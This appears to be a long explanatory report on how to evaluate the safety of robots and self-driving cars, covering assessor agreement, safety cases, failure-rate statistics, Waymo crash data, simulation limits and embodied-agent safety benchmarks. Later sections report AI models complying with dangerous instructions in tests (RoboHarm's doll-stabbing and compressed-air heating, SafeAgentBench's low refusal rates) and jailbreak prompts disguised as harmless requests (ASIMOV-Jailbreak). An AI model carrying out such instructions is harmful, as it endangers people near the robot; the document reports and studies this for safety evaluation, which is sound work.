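Kappa is 0 if the teams agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.59 in the first trial and 0.70 in the second, which are moderate and substantial agreement respectively by a common rule of thumb. That is respectable for human judgement, but if two teams agreed on 77% of ratings and their disagreements were independent, they would give a robot identical ratings on all five T-level dimensions only about 27% of the time.

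Agreement also tended to be lower for the higher capability levels. Slides from a 2007 conference of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, listed inconsistency at CMMI levels 4 and 5 as a current problem. This is a concern for a robot scheme because robots at the top levels would be allowed to work with the least supervision.

Disagreement between assessors is a reason to have two teams assess any robot near a boundary and to publish their separate ratings. Grading is still worthwhile, since doctors and judges disagree too.

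### A safety case without a level

An assessor could also skip the level and judge a safety case for one stated use. The top claim would have the same kind of boundary as a T-level claim. For example, it could be "the warehouse robot is acceptably safe when it picks listed cartons on a dry floor near briefed adults". Narrower claims would support it, such as "the arm stops in time" and "the robot recovers safely from a dropped carton".

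A safety case does not combine grades into a total, so a good score for record-keeping cannot make up for evidence for recovery that is too weak. Two assessors may still disagree, but they will disagree about a specific point that the maker can test. UL Solutions, a testing company, promotes safety cases under UL 4600 for both certification and self-assessment, so this approach is already available for autonomous vehicles.

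A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, and a skilful writer can make thin evidence sound convincing. The assessor must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which amounts to a scale with two levels. Researchers have tried to add explicit estimates of confidence to safety cases. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) calls this a good starting point but finds that engineers still lack a comprehensive set of methods for handling uncertainty in embodied systems.

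A family buying a kitchen robot won't read hundreds of pages, but the top claim would fit on the box. If it read "Assessed for picking cartons on dry floors near trained adults", they would know that nobody had assessed the robot for their kitchen, which they couldn't learn from "Level 3". Such labels would be less convenient for an insurer comparing forty warehouse robots, because each maker could word its claim differently and the claims would have no set ranking.

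## How much operating experience would a level need?

The maker of the warehouse robot would like its two years without a serious injury to count towards a level. The strength of this evidence depends on exposure, the amount of operation in which someone could have observed a failure. If ten robots each worked 4,000 hours a year, the record covers 80,000 hours. That is too few to rule out that these ten robots will seriously injure someone every eight months on average.

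### The rule of three

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently, at a constant average rate. To show that the rate is below a limit r, the maker has to run the robots for so long that a robot at the limit would very probably have failed. The chance that a robot with a rate of exactly r gets through t hours without a failure is e to the power −rt. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

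$$e^{-rt} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the maker needs 3 million failure-free hours.

| Limit (dangerous failures per hour) | Failure-free hours needed | One robot, running continuously | 1,000 robots, running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
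| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (the weak end of PL e) | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

The rule can also convert operating hours into an injury rate. Dividing 3 by 80,000 hours gives one injury per 27,000 hours. Ten robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would reach 27,000 hours in about eight months.

"95% confidence" means that a robot at the limit would fail this test 19 times out of 20, not that this robot has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

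### What one failure costs

If one failure occurs, the maker needs about 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million to support the same claim. Two failures raise the requirement to 6.3 million hours, three to 7.8 million and ten to 17 million. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The bell curve is inaccurate for so few events. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) raises this objection to earlier estimates for cars and proposes a criterion that covers zero to ten fatal crashes.

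The maker has to decide in advance how many failures it will allow. Suppose it plans for 3 million hours without a failure but extends the test to 4.7 million hours if one occurs. A robot whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

A robot ten times safer than the limit can still fail the test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3 million hours. A maker that expects this should plan a longer test that allows one or two failures.

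### What the rule takes for granted

The rule assumes that failures are independent. A thousand robots with the same software share its bugs, and a network outage could make all of them fail in the same minute. If they all work in one warehouse, they also encounter the same shelves and people, so their hours contain much less variety than you would expect from the total.

The system must also stay the same. A thousand robots running around the clock can collect 3 million hours in 125 days, but their brake pads will then be only 125 days old, so the test doesn't cover longer-term wear.

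The operating hours must also be representative of the robot's normal use. If the 125 days run from May to September, they include no icy loading bays and no Christmas rush. Hours in empty aisles give little evidence of how safe the robot is near people. If the limit is one injury per million hours near people, and people are near the robot for a tenth of the time, the maker needs 30 million hours of operation to get 3 million hours near people. Somebody also has to notice and record every failure, which is far from certain when customers do the reporting.

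### The 2016 calculation for cars

The best-known application of this arithmetic is to driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
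|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the maker wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% better, they would need 215 billion miles to show a lower death rate, because the two rates would be so close. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the safety of these cars before their release.

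These figures are minimums because they are based on the assumption that the fatality rate for human driving is exactly known and constant. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The argument was not new either. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the paper mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who made the argument in aerospace almost a quarter of a century earlier. In the same thread, Koopman calls the paper dated because researchers have since found many more reasons why such a calculation might not show that a car is acceptably safe.

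### What robotaxi miles show now

Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet was larger than any real fleet in 2016. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. On its safety website, Waymo compares its crashes over these miles with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most.

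| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals are calculated from the published reductions on the assumption that the human rates are exact, which they aren't. For example, the any-injury benchmark includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and that share may differ between cities.

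The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo needs the police report to count a crash as serious, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the rate would double, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

The most recent peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers fewer miles, 56.7 million, and divides the crashes into 11 types. At junctions, airbag crashes between vehicles were 91% less frequent than the human benchmark, with a confidence interval from 76% to 98%. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent. Several of the researchers work for Waymo,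 but the crash reports are public, so other people can check them.

An outside group has reached similar results by a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety preprint that has not yet passed peer review, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Robotaxi companies had to report even scratches, so the researchers read each crash description and counted only those crashes that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

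The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

Waymo's vehicles also had fewer insurance claims than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

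Some of the benefit comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between robotaxis and human drivers in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injuries.

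The data are enough to settle the comparison with human drivers for ordinary injuries, airbag crashes and probably serious injuries, at least for Waymo on city streets in these places. They don't show that the cars are as safe as they could be, because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### Why deaths are still unsettled

Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would also have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

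The same human rate would produce about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo could show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower only if its cars had been in at most one fatal crash, regardless of fault. This estimate is rough because the mix of cities has changed since 2024. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries.

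Waymo has now almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody has died and the system has not changed over that distance.

### Crashes without miles

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was active within the previous 30 seconds. In June 2025 it raised the damage threshold for reporting, which excludes many minor crashes. But no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 70 of the crashes that the researchers thought worth reporting to the police involved Cruise, Zoox and other companies, but without mileage nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

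Estimates of the missing mileage are crude. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates the 2025 total for all US operators at about 187 million miles. It scales up Waymo's mileage using the average of two figures for the company's market share, 49% and 68%.

Jang avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their rate. Single-vehicle crashes, for example, make up a much smaller share of robotaxi crashes than of human ones. This method can include every company, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more often than people do.

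Even the count of serious crashes can mislead. Some researchers treat a crash as serious if a vehicle had to be towed. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although robotaxis are usually stationary when another vehicle hits them. Operators tow a robotaxi that can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. When all tows were included, crashes while reversing appeared to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the robotaxis' serious crashes involved reversing.

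### Robots have even less data

No public dataset seems to pair injuries with hours of operation for humanoids, warehouse robots or home robots. He, Jia and colleagues (2025) can cite cases of robots hurting people, but not how often this happens.

US employers must already report a work-related death to OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital stay within 24 hours. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and found 77 robot accidents, 23 of which involved mobile robots. The reports don't include the number of robots in use or their operating hours, so they can't be used on their own to calculate an accident rate. For consumer products, US companies must report dangerous defects and manufacturers in the EU must report serious accidents, but neither has to report how long people used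 the product.

The IIHS researchers want mileage reported in a standard form by month, place and type of operation. The equivalent for robots would be operating hours by site and software version, with hours near people listed separately. Makers could collect this easily, since most robots already keep logs.

A popular home robot would accumulate operating hours quickly. If 10,000 families each used one for two hours a day, they would reach 3 million hours in 150 days, but they would be the test subjects during that time.

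### Learning from near misses

Near misses are much more common than injuries, so a maker can learn from them sooner. Suppose in 1,000 hours the robot's arm comes within 30 centimetres of someone 100 times, within 20 centimetres ten times, and within 10 centimetres once. The number falls by a factor of ten with each 10 centimetres closer. If the pattern continues, the arm will touch someone once every 10,000 hours, and the maker can estimate this from only 1,000 hours of operation.

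*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a formal version that uses extreme value theory. For cars, analysts measure the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. They fit a curve to the smallest gap from each stretch of driving and use it to estimate the chance that the gap reaches zero, which means a crash.

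This method's weak point is its assumption that injuries continue the pattern of near misses. A robot that detects people but leaves them too little room will have many near misses before it hits anyone. A robot that mistakes the worker in the brown jacket for a carton may grab her without ever having come close to her before. If the robot counts near misses with its own cameras, it will also overlook those with people it fails to detect. He and colleagues acknowledge that real data often don't satisfy the theory's assumptions, and that errors in the fitted curve can distort the result.

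### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers usually have some evidence about a robot's failure rate before it starts operating, such as component data, tests of an earlier model, or records from a similar robot. Bayesian statistics lets them express this knowledge as a probability distribution over the failure rate, called a prior, and update it as the robot accumulates operating hours.

Suppose the prior makes higher rates exponentially less likely, with an average of one dangerous failure per 2 million hours. This prior is mathematically equivalent to 2 million failure-free hours, so the maker needs only 1 million more to be 95% sure that the rate is below one per million hours.

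That saves two thirds of the testing, but only by substituting the prior for it. The prior alone put the chance of meeting the limit at about 86% before any testing. A maker who chose a prior with an average of one failure per 3 million hours would not have to test at all. An assessor should therefore ask where the prior came from and recalculate the result with a more pessimistic one.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

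*TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, and measured a crash about every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. A few thousand miles are enough to detect a crash rate that high, but testing a good system takes either an enormous number of miles or a test that concentrates on the rare cases.

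Accelerated testing stages rare, difficult situations more often than they occur in ordinary operation. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching worker, and a warehouse robot mishandles 1% of those encounters but none of the others. Its failure rate in ordinary operation is one in 100,000 encounters, so a tester would need to watch about a million encounters to see ten failures. If the tester staged 10,000 encounters with dummies, half of them crouching, the robot would fail about 50 times.

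The raw failure rate of 0.5% is far too high, because crouching was 500 times as common in the test as in the warehouse. The tester corrects for this by counting each failure as 1/500. Statisticians call the method importance sampling:

$$\frac{50 \times \tfrac{1}{500}}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

The test gave the right answer and was about a hundredth as long, but the tester had to know that one encounter in 1,000 involves crouching. If the figure at a customer's site is one in 50, the failure rate there is 20 times higher than estimated.

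The tester also had to know that crouching was the danger. By the rule of three, 5,000 failure-free encounters with standing dummies rule out only failure rates above 0.06%, which is 60 times the estimate for the whole robot. The tester therefore needs other evidence, such as years of ordinary operation, that the robot handles standing people well. If the real danger is people on ladders and nobody tested a dummy on a ladder, the estimate will leave out that risk.

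### Provable probabilistic safety

He et al. propose combining proof with sampling to show that a robot's average failure rate is below a threshold, and then lowering the threshold as the robot improves. They consider it impractical to prove that a robot is safe in every situation, because there are too many possible situations in homes and streets. They also think ordinary testing is not enough, because it gives no guarantee.

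Engineers would start by identifying the situations in which they can prove that the robot never fails. For the warehouse robot, these might include rolling straight towards a person standing on a dry floor, as long as the sensors report the distance correctly. They would estimate the failure rate in all other situations by sampling, and add an allowance for each way the estimate could be wrong:

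$$\text{measured rate} + \text{behaviour gap} + \text{sampling error} + \text{scenario error} < \text{threshold}$$

The behaviour gap arises because the robot may act differently in a test than at work. Sampling error is chance variation in a limited number of trials. Scenario error arises if the test contains the wrong mix of situations.

Suppose the threshold is 10 failures per million encounters. The engineers measure 2 and allow 2 for the behaviour gap and 3 for sampling error, which leaves 3 for scenario error. All the failures involve crouching workers, whom the robot mishandles 0.2% of the time, and the engineers assumed that one encounter in 1,000 involves crouching. At a site where five in 1,000 do, the failure rate is 10 per million instead of 2. The scenario error is then 8, which exceeds the 3 allowed, so the proof no longer holds.

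This is the weakest part of the proposal, because someone has to put a reliable upper limit on how much the real world differs from the test. He and colleagues suggest modelling the mix of situations with generative AI trained on verified data, but they leave a tight limit to future research. More trials would shrink only the sampling error. The proposal is still a research plan, and He and colleagues don't report applying it to a complete robot. Even so, listing each error separately is useful, because a maker who quotes only a measured failure rate in effect assumes the other three are zero.

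### What an update does to the record

A retrained controller can behave differently in any situation, so on the strictest reading each update resets the count of operating hours to zero. A thousand robots running day and night collect about 720,000 hours in a month, so if the maker retrains the controller every month, no version will reach 3 million hours. Reaching that total within a month would take about 4,200 robots.

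Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions. It argues that smaller groups would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that researchers also pool data from different manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for Waymo's website, which reports how the service as a whole has affected safety. Waymo uses separate tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

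Operating hours from an old version can also be evidence about a new one if the same process produced both. Teoh and colleagues note that their 68% reduction is close to the 64% that two of them had found for Google's cars in 2017 and the 55% in a 2024 study. They take this as a sign that the company has maintained its level of safety as its technology changed and its territory grew.

That argument treats each version as one draw from the maker's development process, so the number of versions matters as well as the number of hours. Suppose a robot maker has released 24 monthly updates, and none has turned out to be dangerous. The maker can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one update in eight is dangerous, even assuming that a dangerous update would have been discovered within its month.

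Carrying over hours is most convincing for parts that the update did not touch, such as the scanner and brakes. For the controller, the maker could count only a fraction of the old hours. If it counted 2 million old hours at half weight, it would need 2 million new hours to reach 3 million. It could justify the fraction by running both versions on the same recorded situations and checking how often their decisions differ, but nobody has a standard way to convert that rate into a weight.

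Pooling operating hours from all versions at full weight can hide a bad update. Suppose the old version ran for 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, and the new one averages one per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit. The new version has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If it does, the pooled record will show 3.1 million failure-free hours, and the system will appear safer than it did before the update.

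The maker can limit the damage by sending the update to 50 robots first and monitoring their near misses and protective stops. Those robots would take 83 days to collect 100,000 operating hours, and a maker on a monthly schedule would release two more versions in that time.

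## What can simulation and benchmarks establish?

Sending an update to 50 robots first still puts the people around those robots at risk. Tests before release should find a bad update while the robot can hit only a dummy or a simulated person. They are also faster, since a simulator can run thousands of encounters overnight. But each kind of test leaves out part of the robot's real work, which limits what could be concluded from it when assigning a level.

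### From recorded images to a real warehouse

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends raising the realism and physical danger of tests gradually. If the maker of the warehouse robot has retrained its controller to recognise crouching workers, the sequence might be:

| Stage | What the maker does | Contact | Timing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline model test | Shows the model recorded images and checks its answers | None | How long the model takes to answer | People in recordings, who cannot react |
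| Simulation | Lets the controller drive a simulated robot | Approximate forces | Realistic only if the simulated world keeps moving | Scripted people |
| Hardware in the loop | Connects the robot's real computer and safety circuit to a simulated body | Approximate forces | Real delays in the electronics | Scripted people |
| Controlled physical trials | Runs the real robot in a closed test hall | Real impacts, slips and braking | Real delays in the whole robot | Dummies and briefed volunteers |
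| Limited pilot | Runs a few closely watched robots at chosen sites | Real contact, including some wear | Real delays, including busy networks | Workers who get used to the robot, and visitors |

In operation, the model's output affects the next image it receives, which doesn't happen in an offline test. A robot that turns slightly too far sees a shelf from an angle that may be missing from its training data. Small errors also add up over a long job. If a task has 20 steps and the controller gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only about 82% of the time. Simulation can reveal these failures because the controller's errors carry over into the steps that follow.

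Hardware-in-the-loop testing can reveal delays that an ordinary simulation misses. A controller might respond within 0.05 seconds on an office computer but take 0.4 seconds on the robot's own computer after three hours in a hot warehouse. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would roll about half a metre further before it responded. Testers can also inject faults, such as a wrong timestamp or a lost network connection, and check whether the robot detects them and falls back safely.

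Controlled trials are the earliest stage with real contact, and a pilot is the earliest with people doing their ordinary work. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports a pilot in which Apollo 2 humanoids sorted metal brackets on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. They ran Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google DeepMind's newest robot model, and succeeded 96% of the time, according to the company. That is good evidence that they could do the job there, but it isn't a safe-success rate because it measures completed work and not violations.

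Results from one stage can also be used to improve another. If a carton slips in the test hall, the maker should add that slip to the simulator and test every later version on it.

### How much a simulator can hide

A simulator can make a task much easier than it would be for a real robot. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with AI coding agents, which can steer a simulated robot directly or write software that does. In the easiest setting, the agents could read the exact position of every object and restart as often as they liked. In the standard setting, they had only the robot's sensors and usually no restarts. The strongest agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of 391 tasks in the easiest setting but only 30% of the same tasks in the standard one. A warehouse robot can't look up a carton's exact position or undo a drop, so the lower figure is more relevant.

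The standard setting still paused the world while the agent was thinking. For 54 tasks, most of which involve moving objects or opponents, the researchers also let the world keep running:

| Agent | Tasks solved with pauses | Tasks solved without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Each agent had one attempt per task, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but all three did worse. A simulated toddler is easy to avoid if the simulation pauses whenever the robot is computing its next action. An assessor who receives a simulation score should therefore ask whether the simulation paused during computation, and what information it gave the controller that a real robot would have had to obtain for itself.

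### Three abilities in one cup of tea

Benchmarks for embodied agents use the word "safety" for at least three abilities: refusing a dangerous instruction, noticing a hazard while planning a harmless task, and moving safely. A robot can have one without the others.

GRASP Lab gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug and harmful onto a hand. A kitchen robot might refuse to pour boiling water over a grandmother's hand and, when she asks for tea, move a power strip away from the mug before pouring. It could still scald her if she reaches for the mug at half a metre per second while it is acting on a camera image that is 0.4 seconds old, because her hand would be 20 centimetres from where the image shows it. The instruction and the plan were both safe, so a benchmark that scores only those would give the robot full marks.

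### Refusing a dangerous instruction

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) measures how often agents reject hazardous household tasks and how often they carry them out. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it has 750 tasks and covers ten kinds of hazard, including fire and falls. The best of nine early agents rejected only 10% of the hazardous tasks, and five agents rejected none. Agents that refused an openly dangerous request often complied when the harm was part of an ordinary chore, such as moving boxes to an exit and thereby blocking an escape route.

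An agent may leave a hazardous task unfinished because it is careful or because it is clumsy. To separate the two, *SafeAgentBench* uses a simple model of the tasks that an agent doesn't refuse:

$$P(\text{hazardous task completed}) = \theta(1-\alpha)$$

Here θ is the agent's planning ability, which the testers can estimate from safe tasks, and α is its tendency to avoid the danger in some other way. An agent that completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of the hazardous tasks it accepts has an α of 25%. The calculation works only if the safe and hazardous tasks are equally difficult.

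*SafeMind* (2025) later found that the responses of an agent running on GPT-4o also depended on wording. The agent rejected 37% of hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed but only 13% when they were abstract. It finished 42% of longer tasks safely and 8% unsafely, and left half incomplete, so 16% of the tasks it finished were done unsafely.

The newest refusal scores come from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of dangerous requests disguised as harmless ones, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. According to Infobae, Gemini 4 Argon, which supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, gives 98.8% and 73.5%, and puts the number of prompts at 1,500. Both pairs of figures come from the company, and no outsider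 has verified them. Depending on which pair is right, about 8 or 18 of the 1,500 prompts got past Gemini 4 Argon.

That is a large improvement, but the score measures failures per prompt, while PL e limits failures per hour. If a home robot received one such request every 1,000 hours and wrongly accepted 0.5% of them, it would accept one every 200,000 hours on average, which is 50 times the highest failure rate that PL e allows for a safety function. PL e doesn't apply to refusals, so the comparison is only about scale, but it shows why 99.5% may not be enough.

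A robot that refused every request would score 100% on a safety test containing only dangerous requests. The safety suite in Wang and colleagues' exam therefore mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones. Adversarial inputs, such as misleading instructions or altered images, can defeat safeguards that work well in ordinary use.

### Dangerous instructions on real arms

Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* describes RoboHarm, a standardised test on real hardware. Three AI systems controlled the same pair of robot arms and received five dangerous instructions, 20 times each. The instructions included stabbing a baby doll and heating a can of compressed air. People judged every trial.

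| System | Refused for safety | Completed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 60 | 38 |
| MolmoAct2 | 0 | 6 | 94 |

All 20 of Claude Fable 5.1's refusals were for the doll. It refused none of the other four instructions and heated the can in 16 of 20 trials. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in words, so it probably did the least damage because it lacks skill. If its developer, Ai2, improved only its dexterity, the model would probably complete more of the dangerous tasks.

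Using identical arms and instructions makes the systems easier to compare, but RoboHarm used a single wording for each instruction and only five scenes. Even 20 refusals in 20 trials are statistically compatible with a system that obeys that exact wording about one time in seven. They provide very little evidence of how the system would respond to a differently worded request.

### Noticing a hazard while planning

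*IS-Bench*, by Lu, Chen and colleagues, tests whether agents deal with hazards that come up during harmless chores. It has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 hazards. For instance, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate might discover that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet.

The benchmark checks for safety at the risky step as well as at the end of the task. If an agent puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate, the final scene looks clean, but the apple is already contaminated. Lu and colleagues report both the share of tasks completed and the share completed safely, under three kinds of prompt. The models below are now old, so their scores don't represent current models, but the pattern is still informative.

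| Model (completed / completed safely) | General reminder about safety | Told to list the risks first | Given the exact safety conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% / 34% | 54% / 34% | 76% / 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% / 43% | 75% / 53% | 66% / 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% / 39% | 56% / 34% | 84% / 66% |

Asking GPT-4o to list the risks first made it complete far fewer tasks but did not increase the share it completed safely. Giving it the exact safety conditions doubled that share. The models could follow safety rules reasonably well but often failed to recognise when they needed one. This is a serious weakness for a home robot, because nobody there will list the safety rules for each task.

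The mix of hazards also affects the score. With only a general reminder, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 91% of the conditions that applied after a risky step, such as switching off a stove it had used. It met only 30% of those that applied beforehand, such as moving an oil bottle away from the burner. Three quarters of the benchmark's hazards involve conditions that apply after the risky step, and the model scored 74% overall. With equal numbers of each kind, it would have scored about 60%.

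Lu and colleagues acknowledge that only the robot's own actions change the simulated home in IS-Bench. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a robot would notice a toddler who arrives halfway through a task.

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, built a larger set of 2,027 tasks in eight hazard categories as part of a framework called Safe-BeAl. They found that language models were unreliable judges of safety, so they checked each action and the final state against fixed rules. Their training method made agents 8.55% to 15.22% safer than agents based on GPT-4. Fixed rules make the results easier to reproduce, but they can only catch hazards written into them.

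To find hazards that people would probably not think of, the researchers first watched what agents did wrong, such as taking food out of the fridge and leaving the door open. They then had language models play roles such as firefighter and parent to generate more tasks from these examples. Robot makers could copy this method, but a language model may miss the same dangers as the agent it helps to test.

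### From judging pictures to stopping near people

Successive versions of Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark have come closer to testing what a robot does. The original version, from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), used questions about images and written scenarios, some based on real injury reports. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) scored the answers by how often they agreed with human judgements of what was safe. These scores measure how well a model recognises danger. A robot needs that ability, but it can still knock over a pan that its model has correctly identified as hot.

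*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and the limits of particular robot bodies, such as how much an arm can lift. According to *ARC*, every leading model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the body, the physics and the images together. Those models are now out of date. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* suggests that closing such gaps would help AI systems meet standards like ISO 13849. It would help, but a question-and-answer score does not provide the failure rate per hour that an ISO 13849 performance level requires.

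*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the next step, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Asking for help matters at any level where a supervisor is the fallback. Parada also reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 became better at detecting people and stopping the robot when someone comes too close.

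This resembles the warehouse robot's protective stop but has much weaker evidence behind it. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind itself calls the feature "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A manufacturer could use the feature to reduce how often the protective stop is triggered, but not to replace that stop.

Infobae reports that, according to the company, safe task completion for Gemini Robotics 2.5 rose by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. These gains are hard to judge without the starting rates. An increase of 43% could take a robot from 35% to 50%, or from 65% to 93%. To support a maturity level, the company would have to publish the rates themselves, along with how close the people were and how they moved.

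### Do simulated results carry over?

In 2024 Xuanlin Li, Kyle Hsu and colleagues built simulated copies of real robot set-ups and compared the same controllers' success rates in simulation and on the real robots. For a Google robot, the correlation between the two was about 0.92 on average, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The success rates themselves still differed. One controller picked up a drinks can in 57% of simulated trials and 76% of real ones.

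A high correlation between simulated and real success rates means that the simulator is good at ranking controllers, which is useful for choosing between two updates, but the simulated rates can still be wrong. For example, three controllers might succeed 95%, 85% and 75% of the time in simulation and 65%, 55% and 45% of the time in reality. The correlation is exactly 1, but a maturity level that required 90% success in simulation would admit a robot that succeeds 65% of the time in reality.

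Newer simulators use AI models to generate video of what would happen next. Google DeepMind compared one with more than 1,600 real trials of eight controller versions on five tasks, and found that it predicted the versions' relative performance well. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that such predictions of progress and danger need calibration, stated uncertainty and checks against real movements.

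Task success is also easier to predict than injury. A simulated collision can look realistic but have the wrong force. Under the impact formula in ISO/TS 15066, simulating a chest at half its real stiffness makes the force about 29% too low, so a robot that exceeds the force limit could appear to pass. The simulated stiffness needs to be checked against real measurements, as do the friction of wet tiles, the delay of a camera and the way a startled person moves.

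The maker should therefore repeat a sample of simulated scenarios on the real robot, including some that the simulator marked as safe. If 4 out of 200 scenarios marked as safe end in a violation in the test hall, the simulator is wrong in 2% of its safe results. It may still be useful for finding problems, but it could not support a claim that violations occur only once in a million encounters.

### Why counting episodes is not enough

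A million simulated encounters may all test the same weakness, so *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends measuring coverage by the conditions that affect capability and risk rather than by the number of episodes.

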